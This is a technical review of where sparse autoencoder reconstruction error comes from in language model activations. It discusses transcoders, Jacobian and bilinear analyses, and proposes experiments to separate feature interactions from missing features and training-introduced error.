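Another way to isolate new computation is to subtract everything that an earlier layer already predicts. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fit an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from the stream at one layer to the stream several layers later, and train the later autoencoder only on the remainder:

r = x_later − (A x_earlier + c)

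In the worked example, this would remove a, b and the linearly predictable part of the conjunction, leaving (a − 0.1)(b − 0.1)e₃. The conjunction accounts for about 5 percent of the activation's variance but all of the remainder's, so training an autoencoder on the remainder favors learning the conjunction much more strongly.

Poduval and colleagues used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, with 65,536 latents for each layer, of which 40 to 320 were active. The autoencoders explained 70 to 83 percent of the variance in these reduced targets, compared with 82 to 90 percent for ordinary autoencoders on the full activations. A sparse sum of directions can therefore express most of what the intervening layers add, including any common interactions.

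The percentages may be lower because newly computed content is harder to reconstruct, or because the map removed variance that the autoencoder reconstructs well. Suppose an autoencoder misses 10 of 100 units of variance, and the map removes 40 units that the autoencoder had reconstructed perfectly. The autoencoder now misses 10 of 60 units, so its error rises from 10 to 17 percent even though it reconstructs the remaining variance as well as before.

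The remainder also mixes attention and MLP outputs from six layers. The map uses only the same token's earlier activation, so anything that attention brings in from other tokens stays in the remainder unless that activation predicts it.

These experiments give slight evidence that errors carry over from layer to layer. When Poduval and colleagues replaced all four Pythia layers with ordinary reconstructions together, the loss rose by much less than the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone, especially with few active latents. Shared errors would explain this, because if the four autoencoders missed much of the same content, removing it once would cause most of the increase. Alternatively, the loss may have limited room to rise once the model is already doing badly.

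The new autoencoders generally preserved the model's predictions better, although on Pythia they explained less of the activations' variance. Poduval and colleagues infer that their method directs the latents towards content that later layers use. However, the comparison is not at equal sparsity, because their method builds its reconstruction of a later layer on its reconstructions of the earlier ones. With k active latents at each layer, the reconstruction of the fourth layer draws on up to 4k latents, while an ordinary autoencoder's draws on only k.

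### Transcoders and the meaning of their error

A transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder:

ŷ = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is now the input of the layer and σ sets most of the latents to zero. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe it as a wider MLP layer with sparse activations that approximates the original. They trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

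The error of a transcoder is f(x) − ŷ, where f is the function the MLP layer computes. An autoencoder on the same output receives f(x) and only has to encode it sparsely, whereas a transcoder has to compute f(x) from the layer's input. For the conjunction in the worked example, each can succeed with one latent. The autoencoder's latent copies the third coordinate of the output, and the transcoder's latent recomputes ReLU(a + b − 1).

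When a layer's function is hard to approximate, a transcoder can leave an error where an autoencoder leaves none, even if no features interact. Suppose a layer squares the strength s of a single feature and writes s² along e₃. An autoencoder needs just one latent to reconstruct the output, because every output lies on one line. A transcoder latent that matches the output at s = 0 and s = 1 gives 0.5 at s = 0.5, where the correct value is 0.25.

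A transcoder can also fail on a layer that is entirely linear. Paulo and colleagues point out that, for a given set of active latents, a transcoder can only apply a low-rank linear map: with 32 active latents, its output varies in at most 32 directions. The linear map that a ReLU layer applies in one region of its input space has a relatively high rank. They therefore add a bypass that carries a linear function of the input straight to the output, and call the result a skip transcoder:

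ŷ = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + Sx + b₂

The matrix S starts at zero and is learned with the other parameters. The table shows the percentage increase in the language model's loss when Paulo and colleagues replaced the MLP output with each prediction. They did not train plain transcoders for the last three models.

| Model | Active latents | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
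| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

With 32 active latents on Pythia-160M, the bypass reduced the damage by about 40 percent. It adds only about 1 percent to the transcoder's parameters, so the extra size is unlikely to explain the improvement. The result with 64 latents is less reliable because the plain transcoder did worse than with 32, which suggests a training problem. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) also summarises the work as showing that transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than autoencoders and that the bypass fixes this.

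A linear bypass can't represent an interaction, because its second difference is always zero. Much of what the plain transcoder missed was therefore a linear function of the layer's input, spread over too many directions for a few latents to represent, although the best linear fit also absorbs a little of each conjunction. In Claflin's results, the linear part of his model also accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The error of a skip transcoder is a better place to look for interactions than the error of a plain one, but it can still include nonlinear responses to single features and failures of training.

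A skip transcoder's bypass carries information that the count of active latents leaves out, so the table does not show that skip transcoders beat autoencoders at equal sparsity. An autoencoder cannot have the same bypass, because it could then copy its input and leave no error.

Skip transcoders can also avoid the mixing in the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to S turns a skip transcoder into a model of the stream after the MLP layer. This model copies the stream before the layer exactly and adds the predicted MLP output, so any error in its prediction comes from that one layer.

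The transcoders in Anthropic's attribution graphs make the error harder to trace. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that these are cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the input of one MLP layer and help predict the outputs of all downstream MLP layers. This design suits features that the model builds up over several layers. But because latents at layer 3 contribute to the prediction for layer 10, an error at layer 10 may come from a latent that failed at layer 3. The per-layer transcoders in that paper do not have this problem.

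### A layer with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small five-layer language model and trained it on simple children's stories. The sparse sum that an autoencoder should find is known for every MLP layer in this model, unlike in an ordinary one. Each MLP layer has 8,192 hidden units but keeps only the eight largest activations on any token, so its output is exactly a sum of at most eight known vectors.

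An autoencoder and a transcoder were trained on the third of the five layers. Each had 8,192 latents, with 8 active. The autoencoder left a normalised squared error of 3.8 percent, and the transcoder left 1 percent. The best match for a true vector also had a higher cosine similarity on average in the transcoder (0.71) than in the autoencoder's decoder (0.47). The transcoder still did better with 4 or 16 active latents and with two other sparsity rules.

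All of the autoencoder's 3.8 percent error is introduced error. It cannot come from a shortage of latents, because a dictionary of the right size and sparsity exists. It also cannot come from interactions that a sum of directions is unable to express, because even when a hidden unit responds to a conjunction, its result is still one of the known vectors. Some of the error may be unavoidable for this kind of encoder, since 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions overlap, and one linear map followed by a selection rule may not be enough to identify which eight are present. The transcoder can avoid this difficulty by copying the layer's weights, but it still left 1 percent, which suggests that training alone can leave some error.

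A transcoder has access to the layer's input and can compute combinations of features, but its advantage over an autoencoder is not a reliable measure of interaction. In this model, the transcoder had a large advantage even though the autoencoder could have given every combination its own latent.

The error is also much smaller than the 20 to 30 percent common in larger models, so it is weak evidence about how much of their error arises in this way. Ordinary MLP layers are not sparse, and another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that this might add to the error. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 hidden units to imitate the sparse one. The ordinary layer left an error of 7.8 percent, and each of its units drew 80 percent of its activity from about 150 of the sparse units.

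If real layers also compress a wide sparse computation into too few units, their outputs will contain deviations of this kind. These deviations would depend on which features occur together, so they would count as interactions by the second difference. But they would be side effects of compression and would not represent concepts like "joy" or "Starbucks". An autoencoder might well leave them in its error, and a purely mathematical test could not distinguish them from the meaningful combinations Claflin has in mind.

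### Which input latents affect an output latent?

The interaction account would be easier to test if each result of an MLP layer depended on only a few features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two autoencoders together, one on the input of an MLP layer and one on its output. They then treated the layer as a function from input latents to output latents. The Jacobian of this function is the table of its slopes, with entries

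Jᵢⱼ = ∂(output latent i)/∂(input latent j)

An entry near zero means a small change in the input latent hardly affects the output latent. With 32 active latents on each side, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token can be nonzero, so the table is small enough to compute during training. Farnik and colleagues penalized the sizes of these entries in addition to the usual reconstruction errors.

On Pythia-410M, the penalty removed most of the Jacobian's large entries with little loss in reconstruction quality and similar interpretability scores. The Jacobian was also much sparser for the trained language model than for a copy with random weights, so the sparsity reflects something the model learned. This sparsity makes it easier to search for interactions, because an output latent that could depend on any of 32 active inputs has 496 possible pairs to check, while one that depends on three of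 them has only three.

Farnik and colleagues also report that the function between latents is mostly linear. They lowered an active input latent by 1, from a median strength of 2.5, and compared the change in an output latent with the change the slope predicts. The two changes nearly matched for 97.7 percent of 10 million pairs.

The test changes only one input latent at a time, so it can miss interactions between them. If an output latent equals the product ab of two input latents, it is a straight line in a when b is held fixed, so it passes the test. The unit ReLU(a + b − 1) also passes. When b is 1, its output equals a, and lowering a from 1 to 0 changes the output by exactly as much as the slope predicts. Detecting the interaction would require checking whether the slope for a changes when b is absent. A sparse Jacobian with straight-line responses is therefore compatible with many interactions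 between small groups of features.

The method also covers only the part of the computation that both autoencoders capture. The function starts from the reconstructed input and ends at the output latents, so it omits anything the layer computes from the input's error, as well as the output's own error. When Farnik and colleagues raised the penalty too far, reconstruction got worse almost entirely in the output autoencoder. Perhaps some of what the layer writes depends on many input latents at once, and the output autoencoder stopped reconstructing it because of the penalty. Or it may be easier for training to reduce the slopes by changing the output latents. The paper leaves this question to future work.

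### Interactions in the weights of bilinear layers

In a bilinear MLP layer, the interactions between features can be calculated from the weights alone. Each hidden unit of such a layer multiplies two linear readings of its input:

g(x) = (w·x)(v·x)

Current language models mostly use gated layers, which do the same except that one of the readings first passes through a nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, report that leaving out that function makes performance only slightly worse. (The bilinear autoencoders discussed earlier are a different idea, since there the products are in the tool and not in the language model.)

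Let d₁ and d₂ be the directions of two features in the input. The second difference from switching them on and off is

(w·d₁)(v·d₂) + (w·d₂)(v·d₁)

All other terms cancel, including those for other features in the input, so the interaction of two features is the same on every token. In a ReLU layer, however, a third feature can change or remove it. The interaction for a whole layer is the sum of this expression over the hidden units, with each unit's term multiplied by its output vector.

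Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer model of this kind on children's stories, along with autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of an MLP layer. One output latent activated on negations such as "not" and "never" and promoted positive words such as "good". Judging by the weights, it responded when a negation latent and a latent promoting negative words such as "bad" were active together. Neither kind of latent had much effect on it alone, so the layer computes something close to an AND.

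They also wrote this output latent's computation as a weighted sum of squares, each the square of a single reading of the input. Two squares dominated, with weights of 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two quantities can likewise be written as roughly one square minus another, as in the earlier arithmetic for "Starbucks". These two squares alone correlated at 0.66 with the latent's actual strength, and at 0.76 on tokens where it was active.

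Pearce and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, but simple structure seems to be common. In three models with up to 16 layers, two squares gave a correlation above 0.75 for most output latents, again counting only tokens where the latent was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44 percent of the variance unexplained.

This is the most direct evidence in this section that MLP layers combine features. The output autoencoder learned the combination, negated sentiment, as an ordinary latent in its dictionary, just as a wider dictionary would learn ab in the worked example. A bilinear layer without biases writes only sums of products, so autoencoders that could not represent products would have found nothing useful in its output.

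The number of combinations the autoencoder missed is still unknown. The main analysis by Pearce and colleagues does not compare the interactions with the reconstruction error. The weights would allow that comparison, because they give the contribution of every pair of input latents to the layer's output, including pairs whose result has no latent in the output autoencoder.

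## Which experiments would separate the two accounts?

Most of the measurements so far are compatible with more than one source of error. The table lists what we would expect if each source alone produced the whole error. We use "missing features" only for features that no MLP layer formed by combining learned ones, because a conjunction with its own direction would otherwise belong in two columns. The predictions and the six experiments after them are our own proposals, although several papers have carried out parts of them.

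| Measurement | Missing features | Interactions | Introduced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction from the activation | good if the features have their own directions | good for a conjunction with its own direction, poor for many overlapping pairs | mostly poor, except for shrinkage |
| Linear prediction from the latents, with the original decoder | poor, unless the features occur with learned ones | poor if the features are rare | good if the decoder fits its latents badly |
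| Prediction from products of latents, after refitting the decoder | poor, unless two latents jointly identify the feature | good | good where latents overlap or compete |
| Change with width at fixed L0 | shrinks steadily | shrinks for common pairs, stays for rare ones | changes little |
| Alignment with interactions measured in the MLP layer | no better than for shuffled pairs | clearly better than for shuffled pairs | weak, and only where a latent for a combination has the wrong strength |

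The last row is the only one where interactions give a result that the other two sources would rarely produce. The other rows help rule out explanations. Real error probably comes from a mixture of sources, so each experiment should estimate a source's share of the error.

### 1. Predict the error from products of latents

The first experiment tests whether products of latents explain error that no ordinary decoder could remove using the same latents:

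1. Train a plain autoencoder, freeze its encoder and record its latents on a large sample of text.
2. Refit the decoder by least squares.
3. On separate text, choose pairs of different latents that are often active together.
4. Give each pair its own vector, multiplied by the product of the two latents. Fit these vectors together with the decoder.
5. Measure the squared error on passages that played no part in the earlier steps.

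The last step needs to split the data by whole passages because a rare pair of features may occur in only one passage. If tokens were split at random, the regression could learn that passage's subject and appear to predict the error from the pair.

One control shuffles the values of each product across tokens to measure how much the extra vectors gain by overfitting. Another is a wider plain autoencoder with the same L0 and total number of parameters. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, each latent adds 1,537 parameters (an encoder vector, a decoder vector and a bias) and each pair adds 768, so about 5,000 extra latents match the parameter count of 10,000 pairs.

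The numbers in the next table are invented. They assume an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, and activations with a total variance of 100.

| Model | Error on new passages |
|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 25.0 |
| Same latents, refitted decoder | 22.0 |
| Refitted decoder and 10,000 products | 19.8 |
| Refitted decoder and 10,000 shuffled products | 22.0 |
| Autoencoder with 21,400 latents, refitted decoder | 20.5 |

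The error fell by 21 percent between the first and third rows, but more than half of that reduction came from refitting the decoder. The products removed 2.2 of the 22.0 that remained after refitting, or 10 percent. The wider autoencoder, which added the same number of ordinary parameters, removed 1.5, or 0.7 less than the products.

If real products did no better than shuffled ones, that would be evidence against common pairs causing much of the error. It would provide little evidence about rare pairs, which the third step leaves out. A large gain over the wider autoencoder would be evidence against independent missing features as the main source of error, but introduced error could still be responsible. A large drop in error from refitting alone would suggest that the decoder was a source of it.

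A difference of 0.7 might also be due to chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of one autoencoder design with three random seeds each. Reconstruction measures distinguished the variants, but on several other benchmarks a different variant scored best with each seed. When comparing two single runs, Chanin's threshold for a reliable difference is about 3.9 times the standard deviation, estimated from five repeats. Chanin derived this threshold for repeated evaluations of the same autoencoder, but the same formula gives a rough guide for repeated training. A difference of 0.7 would exceed the threshold if the standard deviation were 0.1, but not if it were 0.2.

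The scale used to report the gain also matters. For one set of GPT-2 autoencoders, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a median FVU of 0.0068, but a "content" FVU, which discounts the massive activations, of 0.149. A few directions carry most of the variance, so removing a tenth of the error would lower the first figure only to 0.0061. Reporting the gain as a share of the error avoids this problem.

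Two papers have run part of this experiment. Claflin added products without first refitting the decoder. Koromilas and colleagues matched width and sparsity but trained the products together with the latents, so their comparison also depends on how well each model trained.

### 2. Repeat the test where no features interact

The first experiment can measure how much of the gain from products of latents comes from the autoencoder's own faults. It uses the reconstructions x′ of a wide autoencoder, which are by construction weighted sums of known directions. A second, narrower autoencoder trains on x′ as if it were a real activation. Products of the second autoencoder's latents should predict its error only to the extent that missing features or introduced error imitate interaction.

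However, the wide autoencoder may have learned some conjunctions as ordinary latents. If it has latents for "star", "coffee" and "Starbucks", x′ still contains "Starbucks" whenever the original text did, and the narrower autoencoder may miss it. A stricter version of the experiment shuffles the strengths of each latent across tokens before adding up the directions. This makes the latents independent of each other, so a pair of them can't identify a feature that the narrower autoencoder missed. The resulting data would be somewhat less realistic, because the number of active latents would vary less from token to token than it does in real text.

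Suppose, again with invented numbers, that products explain 10 percent of the error on real activations, 7 percent on x′ and 4 percent on the shuffled version. The autoencoder's faults alone could then account for about 4 of the 10 points. Another 3 depend on which latents occur together, and could come from missing features or from conjunctions that the wide autoencoder had learned. The last 3 come from something in the real activations that x′ lacks. If all three figures were about equal, the first experiment would provide no evidence of interaction, even if products explained much of the error.

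The second autoencoder should have the same L0 as the one trained on real activations and an error of about the same size. Otherwise its latents might compete less, and the comparison would understate introduced error. Engels and colleagues used activations of this kind in their synthetic check, but they imitated introduced error with random noise instead of training a new autoencoder, and they did not test products.

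### 3. Measure the interactions inside the MLP layer

Neither of these experiments examines what the MLP layer computes. The third does, and so comes closest to a direct test. It needs one autoencoder on the layer's input and another on its output. For two input latents i and j that are active on the same token, the second difference is

Δᵢⱼ = f(x) − f(x − zᵢdᵢ) − f(x − zⱼdⱼ) + f(x − zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ)

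where x is the layer's real input, f is the layer, and zᵢdᵢ is what latent i contributes to the reconstruction of x. Everything else in x stays in place, including the part that the input autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With 32 active latents there are 496 pairs, and all of their second differences together take 529 evaluations of the layer per token, which is affordable for a sample of several thousand tokens.

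Most current language models rescale the input of an MLP layer to a standard length. Removing a latent changes the input's length before rescaling, and therefore the scaling of everything else, which would give almost every pair of latents a nonzero second difference. The experiment should hold the scale at its original value.

Let T be the sum of Δᵢⱼ over all the pairs on a token, and e the output autoencoder's error on the same token. The quantity of interest is the slope of e on T over many tokens:

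β = Σ(e·T) / Σ(T·T)

β is 1 if the output autoencoder misses the interactions completely and makes no related errors, and 0 if it reconstructs them perfectly. A latent that represents a combination but is always 10 percent too weak gives a β of 0.1. Unlike the first experiment, this one doesn't require learning a vector for each pair from data, so even a pair that occurs once contributes to the result.

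The slope alone does not give the size of the effect. The share of the squared error that T explains is

β²·Σ‖T‖² / Σ‖e‖²

If β is 0.8 but the interactions' total squared length is only a tenth of the error's, the interactions explain just 6.4 percent of the error. The autoencoder would then be missing most of what the layer computes from these pairs, even though nearly all of its error would have other sources.

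The control replaces each second difference with one from another token, where latent i was active with a different partner. This keeps whatever depends on i alone and changes only the pairing. If the error aligns as closely with the shuffled second differences as with the real ones, the alignment does not depend on which latent i is paired with.

If β were near 0 despite large second differences, the layer would be combining features and the autoencoder would have learned the results, which would be strong evidence against the interaction account at that layer. If β were near 1 and T explained a large share of the error, that would be evidence against both alternatives, although a wider dictionary might still be able to learn the combinations. If T explained little of the error at any β, most of the error would have to come from missing features, introduced error, or pairs whose members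 the input autoencoder had not learned.

Groups of three or more features make the slope harder to interpret. If a unit computes abc, each of the three pairs has a second difference of 1 when all three features are present, so T counts the unit's output three times. A bilinear layer has no such groups, and its second differences follow directly from the weights, so the small models that Pearce and colleagues trained, with autoencoders on both sides of an MLP layer, would be a good place to start. Their work provides the interactions, and Ma and colleagues' alternating sums provide a way to average over the other features in an ordinary layer. None of the papers discussed so far compares second differences through an MLP layer with an autoencoder's error.

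### A control with random weights

A layer with random weights also combines its inputs, because it applies the same nonlinear function. A high β in a trained model could therefore reflect combinations that any layer of that shape would produce. Running the first and third experiments on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the result depends on training.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues showed why such a control is needed. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the reconstruction measures and automated interpretability scores were similar for both. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well, with latents that look interpretable,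 even when the model has learned nothing.

Two of the randomized versions are worth copying. The first drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and it resembled the trained model more closely than the actual starting weights did. The second kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding of every token with fresh noise, so the same token had no consistent vector. Autoencoders often reconstructed the second version's activations much worse, so good reconstruction depends on structure in the input even when the weights are trained.

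The comparison would still be imperfect because the two models' latents differ. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tend to respond to one token or a few, while latents from later layers of trained models respond to a wider range. Latents tied to single tokens may rarely be active together, which would leave little for their products to explain. A smaller gain from products in the random model could partly reflect this difference, which is another reason to rely more on second differences. Effects on the language model's loss would not help with this comparison, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the autoencoder.

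### 4. Follow particular pairs as the dictionary widens

If the layer's interactions do appear in the error, a wider dictionary might learn them. Tracking the total error as width grows can't test this, because introduced error caused by a limit on active latents may also stay constant. Tracking individual pairs is more informative.

The experiment starts with a series of autoencoders trained on the output of one MLP layer, all with the same L0 but with widths from about 16,000 to a million latents. The feature pairs come from a single autoencoder trained on the layer's input, because latents in the output dictionaries would split and merge as width changed. For each pair, one measures how much of its second difference remains in the reconstruction error at each width. If pairs follow Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule for concepts, the second difference of a pair that is active together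 on one in 100,000 tokens should mostly disappear from the error once a dictionary has somewhat more than 100,000 live latents.

The best comparison is between feature pairs and single features of the same frequency and strength as the autoencoder gets wider. If pairs remain in the reconstruction error at widths well beyond those where the matched single features disappear from it, this would count against the missing-feature account. If pairs disappear at the same width as the matched features, interactions are just one more kind of missing feature, and the two accounts agree about them. If this held for every sufficiently common pair, it would count against the claim that autoencoders can't express interactions, although rare pairs could still make up much of the error.

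Sparsity has to stay fixed as width varies, because it can affect reconstruction error more than width does. In the GPT-2 experiments from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, doubling the width reduced content FVU from 0.149 to 0.131, while doubling the number of active latents reduced it to 0.113. Doubling the width also raised the number of live latents by only about 70 percent, so the horizontal axis should show live latents rather than nominal width.

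Engels and colleagues have followed linear and nonlinear error across widths, but not the part that products or second differences explain.

### 5. Plant the interactions

Nobody knows whether the features in real activations interact, so the tests need to be validated. Researchers can do this with synthetic data, where they decide which features exist and whether they interact.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the most developed benchmark of this kind. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at once. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only when its more general one does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend autoencoders with 4,096 latents, so that most features have no latent, as is presumably the case in language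 models. Each activation is still a sum of feature directions, so the benchmark contains missing features but no planted interactions.

Adding them would be simple. The software already lets users apply a function to the list of feature strengths before it adds up the directions, and the hierarchies use this mechanism. The same mechanism could set the strength of a reserved feature to the product of two others. Three versions of the data would then cover the main possibilities:

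- conjunctions of common features, each with its own direction
- independent features with the same frequencies, strengths and directions as those conjunctions
- a very large number of weak pair terms, whose directions follow a shared rule

A good test of interaction should give a high value for the first and third versions and near zero for the second. Any value it gives for the second is its false positive rate. The third version would need an extra term in the software, because no list of 16,384 features can hold all the pairs. Training one autoencoder takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU, so running several seeds for each version would be practical.

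Chanin's audit of benchmarks adds a useful control, a "perfect oracle" whose decoder has the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and whose encoder returns their exact strengths. On the standard data, the oracle has no introduced error, so all of its error comes from missing features. Comparing it with a trained autoencoder of the same width would separate these two sources of error more cleanly than any experiment on a real model can. The audit also includes tasks such as detecting whether features 17 and 1,098 are both present, but these conjunctions exist only as labels for a classifier. The activation has no component for them, so they can't appear in an autoencoder's error.

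Experiments on synthetic data show that the error can be large even when features don't interact. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used data in which 3,200 features share 100 dimensions and about 20 are present at once. Its autoencoders had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature. When some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. The remaining 29 percent is as large as the error in many real models. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three designs only 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most common ones.

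When all the features were equally common, the choice of sparsity rule mattered even more. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67 percent of the variance. If an experiment finds interaction with one sparsity rule but not the other on the same activations, it is therefore probably measuring the autoencoder. These features are far more crowded than those in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, so the exact figures may not carry over to language models.

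Better reconstruction can be misleading in the same way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested matching pursuit, an encoder that chooses a latent, subtracts its contribution, and then chooses the next. As they packed the features into fewer dimensions, the encoder explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. It seems to have exploited accidental overlaps between directions. Products of latents might do the same, and the second version of the data would reveal this.

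Smaller data sets can isolate one problem at a time. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 100 features in 50 dimensions, with exactly five present in each activation, and adds the same large constant to one entry. This constant cancels out of every second difference, so any sign of interaction in such data would be an artefact of training.

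Measuring second differences also requires passing the synthetic features through an MLP layer. Heap and colleagues came close to this when they sent synthetic sparse features through a random two-layer MLP and trained autoencoders on the outputs. They measured how sparsely the autoencoders could reconstruct those outputs, but did not examine the error for interactions. Since the input features are known, switching them on and off would give every second difference exactly.

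Results on synthetic data can show that a test gives the wrong answer, but they can't count against either account of real error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, however, suggest connecting synthetic data to real models by building it under different hypotheses about representation and comparing how autoencoders train on each version with how they train on language models. If only the third version reproduced the way real error changes with width and L0, that would be indirect support for many weak interactions.

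### 6. Fix the features and the words in advance

Even if interactions explain part of the error, they might be only side effects of compression. The last experiment can test whether they are meaningful by using a factorial design, if the researchers make every choice before they see the results.

Researchers would first choose pairs of features, such as emotion and informality, and use one set of sentences to find the matching latents. A second set would contain groups of four sentences that differ only in whether each feature is present. For each pair, they would use these groups to compute a vector, the second difference of the autoencoder's error on the MLP output. Adding this vector to the layer's output in new sentences should raise the logits of words that fit the combination. The researchers would have to publish the list of words beforehand.

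Claflin's factorial test met only some of these conditions. He describes the word sets as predetermined, but he chose the unit for its response to the sentences and reported no correction for multiple tests. With 20 pairs of features and one planned test for each, a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, which his p-value of 0.027 would not meet.

The compounds from Koromilas and colleagues' steering test could be reused here. For each compound, they also estimated a direction by subtracting the average activation over 20 sentences without the concept from the average over 20 sentences with it. This direction does not depend on any autoencoder, so one could re-estimate it at the MLP output and check whether the second difference of a plain autoencoder's error points along it. The compounds came from PolySAE's interactions, which would bias a comparison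 of PolySAE with a plain autoencoder but matters less for a test of the plain one alone.

Two comparisons would control for the vector's size and general subject. One adds a vector of equal length from a different pair, and the other adds the separate effects of the same two features without their second difference. If the interaction vector promoted the chosen words no more than these controls did, that would count against Claflin's idea that the error carries the meaning of combinations. A clear effect would still be consistent with missing features, because an ordinary feature for the compound would promote the same words. Only the measurements inside the MLP layer could show whether the model had formed that feature by combining the other two.
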